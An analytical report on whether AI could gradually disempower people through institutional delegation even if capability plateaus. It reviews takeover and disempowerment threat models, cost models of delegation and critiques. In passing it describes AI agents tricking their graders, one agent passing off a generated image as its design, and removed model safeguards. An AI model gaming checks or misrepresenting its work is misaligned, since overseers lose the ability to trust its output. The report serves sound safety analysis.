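# Gradual disempowerment if AI stops improving but keeps spreading through institutions

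## What a plateau in AI means and what disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea at length and assumes that AI systems keep improving. The same loss might also happen if AI systems stopped improving but institutions kept giving them more to do.

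A hypothetical benefits agency buys an AI system to sort claims for housing support, and the system never improves. Because it is cheap and mostly right, the agency lets it handle a larger share of cases each year, and fewer caseworkers remain who have decided a claim from beginning to end. After ten years, an official still signs each refusal, but it is much less clear that the official could find a mistake in the file, explain the refusal to the claimant, or run the office for a month with the system switched off. These abilities make up human oversight in practice, which means that people can understand, question, change and stop what a system decides. The example raises the questions of whether the agency has lost its oversight and whether people could get it back if thousands of offices went the same way.

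### Three kinds of plateau

A capability plateau is a long period in which the best AI systems gain little or no new ability, even if their price or use changes. The term covers at least three situations, which support different conclusions.

In the strictest sense of a plateau, developers stop training new models, and the agency runs the same model in 2036 that it ran in 2026. Its staff can still write new instructions for the model, connect it to more databases and send it more cases.

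With a flat frontier, the best systems stay about as capable as they were, but developers make them cheaper and build better products around them. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes such a future under the heading "Progress Stalls". The OECD rates nine AI abilities, from language to robotics, on a five-level scale, and in this scenario no rating changes between 2025 and 2030. Companies still build applications and customers keep adopting them. The historical comparison is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing for decades afterwards. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank CFG, describes a similar scenario in which AI runs into technical limits and smaller, cheaper models spread. A flat frontier is a less severe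 test of the disempowerment argument than frozen models, because falling prices can themselves lead an office to delegate more.

Slow continued progress is a plateau only by comparison with what developers had hoped for. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes two scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", in which progress slows after 2028. Both get the lowest capability score, one out of five, but even that score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. If institutions lost control in such a world, the modest capability gains might be the reason, so the case would be weak evidence about AI that had stopped improving. Although the two scenarios have the same capability score, adoption is scored at one in "Slow Burn", where legal liability and public opposition hold it back, and at three in "Open Frontier", where cheap and freely available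 models spread widely. The scenarios are stories for testing policy, with no probabilities attached, but they treat capability and adoption as separate variables. The conditional claim about disempowerment depends on that separation because it assumes that AI keeps spreading after it stops improving.

How far delegation grows also depends on why progress stops. Hobbs and colleagues list several possible causes, including technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution and deliberate policy. Public caution strong enough to halt development would probably slow delegation at the benefits agency too. Technical limits could stop progress while investment is heavy and the public broadly accepts AI, which would leave delegation the most room to grow.

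No plateau of any of these kinds had occurred by December 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models finish about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites figures showing that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. "Progress Stalls" put the equivalent figure for mid-2030 at 4 hours, so the best models had already passed the scenario's end point in the month the OECD published it. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems went from slightly better than chance in 2023 to better than human experts by late 2025 on a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions. These measures don't show how well a model would run a benefits office, but they give no sign of a stall. This report assumes a plateau in order to separate the effects of AI's spread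 from the effects of its improvement. If oversight would erode even with capability fixed, slowing AI research would not be enough to protect it.

### From invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton University, supply the usual framework for explaining why an office would keep changing after its technology stopped improving. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four stages. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use them, and adoption is deciding to use such a product. The essay *Lab vs. Life* summarises the fourth stage, diffusion, as the change in procedures, organisations, laws and norms that goes with adoption.

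A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the sequence with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when firms adopt the tool in large numbers. For the benefits agency, diffusion would include new job descriptions, a different appeals procedure, the end of the training course for caseworkers, and perhaps a statute that lets a computer refuse a claim.

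The later stages can continue after invention stops, because they draw on methods that already exist. They also move at their own speed. A public contract may take a year or two, a change in the law may take longer, and the caseworkers who learned the old procedure retire over decades. In slides on the same work, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, which product developers could keep closing without a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. They envision AI far more advanced than that of 2025, not a plateau, but their reasons for expecting slow diffusion also apply to existing models.

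Some researchers have said that existing models would be enough to change a great deal. In an essay responding to a survey about resilience to AI, Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that if people suddenly stopped improving AI models, the changes already under way would gradually transform the world over years, as smartphones and the internet did (Stiennon, 2026). The Government Office for Science expects further gains from new ways of integrating AI into products and work, even after a significant slowdown. It also lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could cause significant harm without dramatic improvements in capability.

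These are expert judgements about transformation, which is different from loss of control. Stiennon does fear that people might lose control of the world without noticing, but his fear is about future systems that outperform any human at most important tasks. He makes no such prediction about the models of January 2026.

### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system part or all of a decision that a person used to make. The agency could pass through all four of the following degrees of delegation using the same model.

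| Degree | What the system does with a claim | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | Summarises the file and writes a draft letter | Reads the file, decides, and corrects the letter |
| AI recommends | Proposes to grant or refuse the claim | Accepts or rejects the proposal before it takes effect |
| AI decides unless someone stops it | Issues a decision after a fixed delay | May open the case during the delay and block the decision |
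| AI decides with no routine review | Issues the decision at once | Sees the case only after an appeal or in an audit |

Officials often say an arrangement has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. Only systems that draft or recommend meet that condition. But an official who has two minutes for each file and has never decided claims unaided may approve every recommendation, in which case the system is in effect deciding the claims, even though its formal role is only to recommend.

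Researchers disagree about how far institutions will move down the table. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, which naturally limits how much institutions hand over to it. The essay contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which people quickly grant AI more and more autonomy.

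A plateau would strengthen both sides of this dispute. If the error rate never falls, the reason for supervision remains. In "Progress Stalls", the systems of 2030 still produce falsehoods and need people to review their work. But a system that stays the same for ten years builds up a long record, and managers who have seen it go wrong in only a few cases out of a hundred may conclude that the reviewers cost more than the mistakes.

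### Senses of disempowerment

Power can mean several things, so its loss can too. The philosopher Adam Bales (Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*) starts from a distinction between power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power to do things, the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. From these he derives three forms of disempowerment:

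- Domination: someone else holds illegitimate power over a person. Legitimate power does not count, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its good.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

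People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines them living well on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Kulveit and colleagues make a related distinction within the economy between relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but steadily lose their share of economic influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

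Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, but his subject is takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, so his conclusion does not settle the matter for a plateau. He mentions but sets aside the route that matters most under a plateau, in which the spread of AI into ever more settings makes the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and shape what happens. Disenfranchisement is the sense of disempowerment that best fits this route, since people can lose influence over an institution even if its software has no goals of its own. A claimant wrongly refused housing support may also suffer a small version of incapacitation.

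### The weak claim and the strong claim

Arguments about a plateau can run together two claims that need very different evidence.

The weak claim is that human oversight erodes inside institutions. For it to be true, offices must keep delegating decisions more fully to AI even though the AI has stopped improving. The people who remain must also lose something they need for oversight, such as time, information, skill or authority, faster than the office replaces it. The claim allows for a reversal, since the benefits agency could meet both conditions and then hire and train caseworkers again after a scandal.

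The strong claim is that humanity will be permanently disempowered, which Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define as permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic means of restoring it. People could still be numerous and prosperous. In their account, institutions transfer important authority to AI, human agency erodes, the means of restoring influence disappear, and only then is the loss permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

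Their notation makes the gap between the two claims easy to see. They write H(t), a number between 0 and 1, for the effective agency people have at time t. Separately they define

Q = P(not E | F),

where F is a hazardous process, such as gradual delegation, and E is the permanent loss of agency. Q is therefore the probability that people avoid permanent loss once the process is under way. Neither quantity comes with a calibrated scale, so this is a way of organising the argument, not of calculating a risk. Evidence that officials approve whatever the system recommends is evidence of a low H in their office. It lowers Q only with a further reason to think that the officials, or their successors, could not recover. A long failure to recover is not proof of permanence either.

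Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave two further reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and later wishing to undo it. They would have no other options, and the system "could clearly stop you". People could lack alternatives under a plateau if the agency had lost its caseworkers, its paper procedures and everyone able to teach the job. Active resistance is much less likely from AI that never improves, because Christiano was describing a collective system far more powerful than humans. The strong claim under a plateau therefore rests mainly on dependence. That dependence would have to hold in a great many institutions at once, including the courts and legislatures that could otherwise order a change, and last longer than people need to relearn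 the work.

### Early history of the idea

The weak claim is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, knew of programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. But his main argument required only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. A faster machine can finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism then comes too late. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. That danger would remain if AI stopped improving. Wiener also discussed the dominance of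 machines over mankind, which the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. He wrote that it comes nearer as machines grow more efficient and work at a higher psychological level, which ties this larger danger to continued improvement.

Christiano extended the worry from single machines to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals they care about, such as less crime. A benefits agency that rewards its system for closing claims quickly has the same problem on a small scale. Christiano argued that society's course would come to depend on the measurable goals and that human control over the levers of power would gradually weaken. He called this failure "going out with a whimper". He also pictured leaders who keep their nominal authority but find that their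 institutions no longer follow their orders.

The 2019 post, however, assumes that machine reasoning keeps improving by trial and error until human reasoning can no longer compete, so it does not describe a plateau. In the comments, Christiano added that he expected the slow phase to be brief, perhaps about a year, before AI progress became extremely fast. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that the slow phase was stable. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the damage, but that if they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

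Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could disempower people without a sudden jump in ability. In their account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over the work, possibly to a point that is "effectively irreversible". But they still describe capabilities increasing incrementally, and the process is driven by machines becoming more competitive than humans in almost every social function. Under a plateau, institutions would have to reach the same point with machines that remain worse than people at much of what people do.

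## The argument for gradual disempowerment with AI capability held fixed

Kulveit and colleagues build their case on six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human action, such as voting, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
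3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If the failures grow together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

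The first two claims describe the world as it already is, so a plateau doesn't affect them. The third is conditional, and a plateau affects whether its condition is met. AI that had stopped improving could outcompete people in some social functions but not others, and the rest of the argument depends on which functions those are.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment works through deliberate acts such as voting, suing, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the responsiveness that comes from institutions needing people's work, taxes and cooperation. For example, a claimant who appeals against a refusal of housing support relies on explicit alignment. Managers at the benefits agency show implicit alignment when they drop a plan to refuse every claim from one district because they expect caseworkers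 to resign or call a newspaper.

Deliberate control and implicit alignment overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it puts pressure only on an employer who needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because no society has ever had to do without it.

The closest real cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to AI, with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. It argues that a government that has little need for its people has little incentive to look after them, and that other governments would end up in the same position once most of their revenue came from taxing AI capital. It therefore recommends taxing AI before then, while governments still have a reason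 to do so.

The comparison gives the second claim some support, but oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens' work may give a government less reason to respond to them, but strong institutions can apparently make up for that. An oil field also needs very few workers, so AI that has stopped improving would resemble one only if it could do most of a country's work with few people involved.

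### The work that present AI could take over

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each agent's result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. In the July 2026 results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Less than a year earlier, the best score was 2.5%.

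The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capability.

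If progress had stopped at the end of 2026, then, most of this work would still have needed people. Even much higher scores would not have shown that AI could replace them, because a system could do well on such tests and still be unable to do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and pointed out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

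Predictions differ widely about how much white-collar work AI would automate if progress stalled. *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?*, a newsletter essay, recounts a disagreement between Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because the work is valuable and data on each job is fairly easy to collect. Patel thought a stall would eliminate less than 25% of white-collar employment, though a loss near that limit would still be large. Both were talking about the weaker models of 2025. Bricken's prediction also requires developers to keep training models on new data, which they could do if the best models stopped improving but not if all training stopped.

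Present AI is bad at checking other systems' work. The Remote Labor Index team built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on older models matched that of the human judges. On two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as the humans did. In one project, an agent had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. The agent's 3D model was crude, so it made the picture with an image generator, and a judge could find this out only by opening the design file. According to the Center for AI Safety, the automated judge failed because judging such work takes the same computer skills that the agents lack. If AI stopped improving, this weakness would remain. A benefits agency that dismissed its human reviewers could buy a second AI system to check the first, but the second would probably miss many of the same errors.

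### How far states would still need workers' taxes

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled what automation would do to government budgets in the European Union, where most governments tax work more heavily than capital. They put the average tax rate at 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. Labour receives about 51.9% of value added, which is roughly the total income that the economy produces, and capital receives the other 48.1%. Multiplying each share by its tax rate gives the revenue as a percentage of value added:

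- Labour: 0.370 × 51.9 = 19.2%
- Capital: 0.196 × 48.1 = 9.4%

Work therefore supplies about two-thirds of the revenue from these two sources.

In the paper's main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task costs 20% less at first, and the economy grows by 12%. Labour's share of value added falls by about 4.5 points. At unchanged tax rates, labour would still supply about 63% of the revenue from the two taxes. Capital would supply more than labour only if labour's share of value added fell to about 35%, a drop nearly four times as large as in the scenario.

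These figures apply fairly well to a plateau. The model compares an economy before and after a single increase in automation, and the spread of existing systems could produce such an increase. The model leaves out unemployment by assuming that every displaced worker finds another job. In the model, wages rise if investors supply as much capital as firms want at a constant price, and fall if the amount of capital is fixed.

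A government in this position depends on AI for revenue far less than an oil state depends on oil. It also has a financial reason to keep people in work, because a euro of wages brings in nearly twice as much tax as a euro of capital income. Bastani and colleagues do not study whether governments that depend on workers' taxes treat citizens better. But if the rentier argument is right about oil, the same reasoning implies that European governments would keep much of their incentive to respond to citizens if AI capability plateaued.

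### Removing the people who restrain an institution

A particular group of workers can become dispensable even while workers as a whole remain indispensable. The third claim is therefore much more plausible for a single office than for an economy. The benefits agency only needs an AI system that can process ordinary benefit claims at a quality it will tolerate, not one that can do everything a caseworker can, and managers can redesign the forms and rules to suit the software.

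An agency may tolerate low-quality work from AI. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a paying client would accept the work. A dissatisfied client can go elsewhere, but someone who applies for housing support has no other agency to turn to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors to make poorly controlled AI bad for business, but that restraint is weaker when the person harmed by an error has no say in buying the AI.

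Besides processing claims, caseworkers notice that a rule produces absurd results, give a confused applicant another week, or refuse an order they think is unlawful. None of this appears in a job specification, and an agency can lose it without anyone deciding to give it up.

The chance that someone objects to an improper order can depend heavily on how many people are needed to carry it out. Suppose a minister gives such an order, and each person needed has an independent 1% chance of refusing or making it public. With 200 caseworkers, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 10 people supervising an AI system, it is about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another and the remaining ten might be braver or more obedient than average. But the chance of an objection can fall steeply even if the AI system is no cleverer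 than the 190 people who left.

A system might be trained to refuse some improper orders, which would restore part of the restraint. But the same refusal or compliance would apply to every case at once, and whoever configures the system would have a say in which orders it refuses. Two hundred caseworkers would each decide for themselves whether to comply, and a minister couldn't quickly change all their minds.

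People can also lose influence while they keep their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. A team that is more productive than people without AI can outcompete them even when its work reflects people's values less well. In the benefits agency, caseworkers who start from AI drafts might close twice as many files and gradually come to apply the rules as strictly as the software does. Colleagues who read each file from the beginning would look slow. If AI capability stays fixed, office work could normally be done by these mixed teams for decades, rather than only for a brief stage before full automation.

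### Bad incentives and links between social systems

The fourth claim depends on AI being good at meeting a target, and existing systems are good enough when the target is easy to count. If the agency rewards closed files, its software can close them by rejecting any application with a missing document, in every district on the same day. The damage would grow with the number of cases the software handled. But software that never improved would not keep finding cleverer ways to close files, so the pattern would stay the same from year to year and auditors would have a better chance of finding it.

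The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe economic power shaping politics and culture, which in turn alter the economy. This could happen without AI improving, and the budget model suggests one way. As automation shifts income from labour to more lightly taxed capital, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. Public services, where employees' pay makes up about 78% of value added, become more expensive relative to other things as wages rise. If governments provide all the services people want as they get richer, the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added. If they keep services at their old volume, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points.

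A finance ministry facing that difference might tell the benefits agency to handle more claims with the same budget, and the cheapest way to comply might be to let the AI system decide cases on which it had previously only made recommendations. That last step goes beyond the model, since Bastani and colleagues do not predict how governments will respond. But if it happened, automation in private firms would have removed people from a public office without any improvement in AI. The pressure would be greater in countries where foreigners own the new capital, because some of the income would escape domestic taxes. The deficit can then grow even if the volume of services does not.

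Links between systems can also limit the damage. Voters who still earn wages and pay taxes can punish a government whose offices treat them badly, and newspapers can sell stories about the worst cases. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress and include only feedback that makes matters worse. The fifth claim alone does not determine which kind of feedback is stronger. Because people would still be necessary to most of the economy, they would have more means of limiting the damage than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

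The sixth claim depends on the developments described in the other claims going badly wrong together. It says that people permanently lose the ability to command resources. At a plateau, though, most people would still be able to sell their work, and the loss of caseworkers in many offices would not establish permanence. An argument for the sixth claim under a plateau would have to explain why people who still run most of the economy could not rebuild the offices they had emptied.

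| Claim | Does it require AI to improve? | Verdict under a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Social systems mostly serve people, without any guarantee | No | Unchanged |
| 2. Deliberate action and the need for people keep them in line | No | Unchanged, with loose support from rentier states |
| 3. Less need for people means less human influence | Only for a general loss of influence | Plausible in particular offices, weak for whole economies |
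| 4. AI pursues bad incentives more effectively | No | Plausible where targets are easy to count |
| 5. Failures spread between systems | No | Possible, but links between systems can also limit damage |
| 6. People lose control of resources and outcomes | Yes, as the authors argue it | Not established |

### Davidson's critique

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts the argument even for AI that keeps improving. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he argues that its convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people it serves, or end with a few people holding power. He can imagine all of humanity losing power even with well-aligned AI, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This is mainly because the small group of people who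 lead the strongest states and AI companies could get truthful advice from superintelligent AI, see what was coming and make a deal to prevent it.

A plateau makes the concentration of power look more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. When an agency replaces 200 caseworkers with software, the caseworkers' discretion passes to whoever gives the software its instructions, perhaps a minister, a senior official or a supplier. Ordinary people lose influence over the institution to those who control the software.

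Another possibility is that nobody gains much. In the comments on Davidson's essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author answered that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. He gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed.

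This is a good objection to the idea that rulers gradually lose power without noticing. But the British example still shows that formal authority can last for centuries after practical authority has gone. A minister could end up like the king on a small scale if no one in the department understood the software well enough to change how it makes decisions. This could happen without a rebellion or an AI system with aims of its own, but the fault would be in one department, and another part of the state could still correct it.

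Davidson's economic objection is that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, or governments could tax the wages. He accepts that wealth would become far more concentrated. The authors' side replied that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that people who can still earn wages are safer because they can work if they lose their savings, while a pensioner who loses a pension might starve.

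Under a plateau, this reply counts against the original argument. Most people would still have wages, so they would not depend entirely on shares or state payments. Another commenter added that people have survived even terribly misaligned governments so long as they remained economically indispensable. That is too optimistic about some governments, but a plateau would keep people economically indispensable. The remaining economic danger is a shift from workers to owners like the one in the budget model.

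Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI could be very good, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and well-aligned AI that is wiser than they are could give them more effective control of their situation. He compares keeping decisions in human hands to letting a ten-year-old make important ones. This argument is much weaker if AI stops improving, because existing AI does not surpass an experienced caseworker in a housing dispute the way an adult surpasses a child. Delegation could still be worthwhile for narrower reasons, such as software answering in a minute instead of six weeks or treating two identical claims alike. An agency would have to weigh those gains against the software's errors, which it could not count on the next version to fix.

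A plateau most clearly strengthens the critique's argument about time. Davidson argues that gradual problems let people learn as they go, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may leave no chance to respond. He concludes that people can put off much of the work on gradual disempowerment until they understand it better. If AI stopped improving, they would have even longer. Auditors could spend years studying the same system, courts could hear cases about it, and legislators could regulate it without worrying that the system would be obsolete before their law took effect.

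But Davidson expects powerful AI to help with the response, and a plateau would remove that help. He thinks moderate misalignment is unlikely to last, because millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would work on the problem for years while the gradual scenario unfolded. Either they would make AI steadily better aligned, or their failure would suggest a more serious problem, such as deliberate sabotage. If capability stayed at its late-2026 level, those systems would not exist, and slightly misaligned software could stay that way for decades. Human researchers could still improve it if developers kept training models. If training had stopped entirely, an agency could change only the instructions, data and procedures around the model.

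Extra time also allows one generation to replace another. Davidson doubts that culture would change radically in his scenarios, partly because he expects people to live much longer, so older generations would not die off. There is no reason to expect longer lives if AI stops improving. Caseworkers who remember how to decide a claim would retire on the usual schedule, and their replacements might never learn. A government that used the first ten years to investigate the software would be in a strong position to act. If it waited thirty years, it might know far more about the problem but have fewer people able to fix it.

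The disagreement over misalignment is partly about what the word means. One commenter defending the original paper argued that current AI systems are already misaligned, so an argument that relies on misalignment assumes little. But Davidson's strongest version of the disempowerment story requires superintelligent systems that people must use to compete and that divert more than 99% of the proceeds to their own purposes. The benefits agency's software has a much smaller fault, such as treating a missing document as evidence of fraud. That fault could harm many claimants, but it does not give the software a growing share of the world's resources.

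### The Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers a rival picture of life after a halt in "Plateau", one of its five scenarios. The scenario begins with a shortage of good training data. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. Adoption continues, but fitting AI into a complicated business takes years of customisation, security reviews and staff training. In 2027 the leading AI company bets on a final training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The scenario then splits into two endings.

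In "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash and many start-ups fail, but the technology stays in use and free alternatives keep prices low. Most people have time to adapt. Doctors learn to cross-check diagnostic systems' recommendations, and by 2029 people increasingly regard AI as an ordinary tool. This is close to the opposite of gradual disempowerment, because the slower pace lets human skill catch up with the machines.

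In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, and the new system can work reliably for long periods. A rival company releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and outsiders remove its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and protesters discover that no one can recall a model once it is on the internet. The ending is much darker, but the scenario begins with a breakthrough, so it describes what might happen when a pause in progress ends and is not evidence about a lasting plateau.

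The relevant ending, "A bright winter", makes a reasonable case that a halt could help, but it assumes the good result more than it explains it. Doctors learn to cross-check the software, but the story does not explain who gives them the time or why hospitals keep paying for that time once the software has a good record. Some of its details also point to a worse outcome. Large AI companies sell products designed to lock in their users, and the companies that survive the crash are those most deeply integrated into businesses and government.

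The ending covers less than two years, from mid-2027 to early 2029. Nearly every doctor in it trained before the software arrived and can tell when a recommendation looks wrong. Similarly, two years after the benefits agency's system stopped improving, most of its experienced caseworkers would still be employed there or easy to rehire. Whether gradual disempowerment occurred would depend on what happened after these doctors and caseworkers had gone.

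## Theory and models of competitive pressure to delegate

An institution can hand more decisions to AI each year even if the AI never improves, because delegation also depends on costs, competitors and budgets. Economists have begun to build formal models of the pressure to delegate, mostly for private firms, and their results apply only partly to a public office such as the benefits agency.

### A firm that saves money while total costs rise

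Suppose a firm pays trained people $10 to review each decision, and assume for simplicity that they make no mistakes. An AI system costs $2 a decision to run. Its errors cost the firm an average of $3 a decision in refunds and repeated work, and cost other people $6 that the firm never pays.

| Cost per decision | People review | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers or software | $10 | $2 |
| Errors the firm pays for | $0 | $3 |
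| **Cost to the firm** | **$10** | **$5** |
| Errors other people pay for | $0 | $6 |
| **Total cost** | **$10** | **$11** |

Delegating saves the firm $5 a decision but raises the total cost from $10 to $11. A rival that delegates can charge $7 and still make $2. At that price, a firm that keeps its reviewers loses $3 on every decision, so its managers may delegate even if they think the software is worse.

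If r is the running cost, the firm delegates when r + 3 < 10, or when r is below $7. If it had to pay for every error, it would delegate only when r + 9 < 10, or when r is below $1. Between $1 and $7, delegation is profitable for the firm but wasteful overall. Below $1, delegation is cheaper even after counting everyone's losses. But this calculation leaves out the value of having people who can understand and stop the system, so a very cheap system could pass the full cost test and still weaken oversight.

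The firm can cross the $7 line even if the model doesn't improve. The software may become cheaper to run, or staff may learn which cases not to give it, which reduces errors. Reviewers' pay may rise. The firm may also shift some of its own $3 onto customers, for example with a contract that rules out refunds.

### How much of the fall in prices would outlast a plateau

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in the Epoch AI essay *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model could score 75% on a doctoral-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6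 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

The saving on the science exam came from a new model, so much of this fall in price might end if models stopped improving. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used more than 21,000 list prices to separate price cuts on existing models from the effect of better models entering the market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Quality-adjusted prices across the market fell by about 40% a year, entirely because more capable models entered at similar prices. Zhu's 40% is much lower than Epoch's figure, partly because it covers the whole market, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest model at each score.

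Better hardware would keep lowering costs even if nobody trained another model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) divided the fall in AI prices among growing competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The price of a given score on a science exam fell about 5.3-fold a year among the best-value models. It fell 4.6-fold among models that anyone can download and run, where sellers have little room for a markup, and the difference roughly measures growing competition. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. Removing that effect from the 4.6-fold fall leaves a 3.2-fold annual fall, which they attribute to better algorithms, including better training data and small models that learn from large ones. The estimates are imprecise, with a 90% interval for the overall fall of 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold.

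These rates imply very different timetables for the firm. Suppose its AI system costs $20 a decision to run at first, and it will delegate once the cost falls below $7:

| Annual fall in running cost | What the rate describes | Time to fall from $20 to $7 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch's average for a fixed score | 5 months |
| 4.7-fold | Epoch's rate two years after a score is first reached | 8 months |
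| 30% | Hardware improvement alone | 3 years |
| 7% | List price of an unchanged model | 15 years |

If all training stopped, the two slower rates would be the better guide. The 7% rate may be too low, because sellers now have little reason to discount an old model when customers who want a lower price can switch to a newer one. Without new models, sellers would have to compete on price. If training continued but the best models stopped improving, developers could keep training smaller models that match them. The cost would then probably fall faster than 30% a year, though in Epoch's figures the decline slows the longer a level of performance has been available.

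Prices could also rise. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's essay, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. If a plateau led those investors to withdraw, the subsidy would end. Another commenter noted that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, but had usable data on too few models to rule one out.

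A plateau in AI capabilities would therefore slow this cause of delegation but not stop it. A firm that would have reached the threshold for delegating in months might take several years, which is still much shorter than a reviewer's career.

### Products, budgets and imitation

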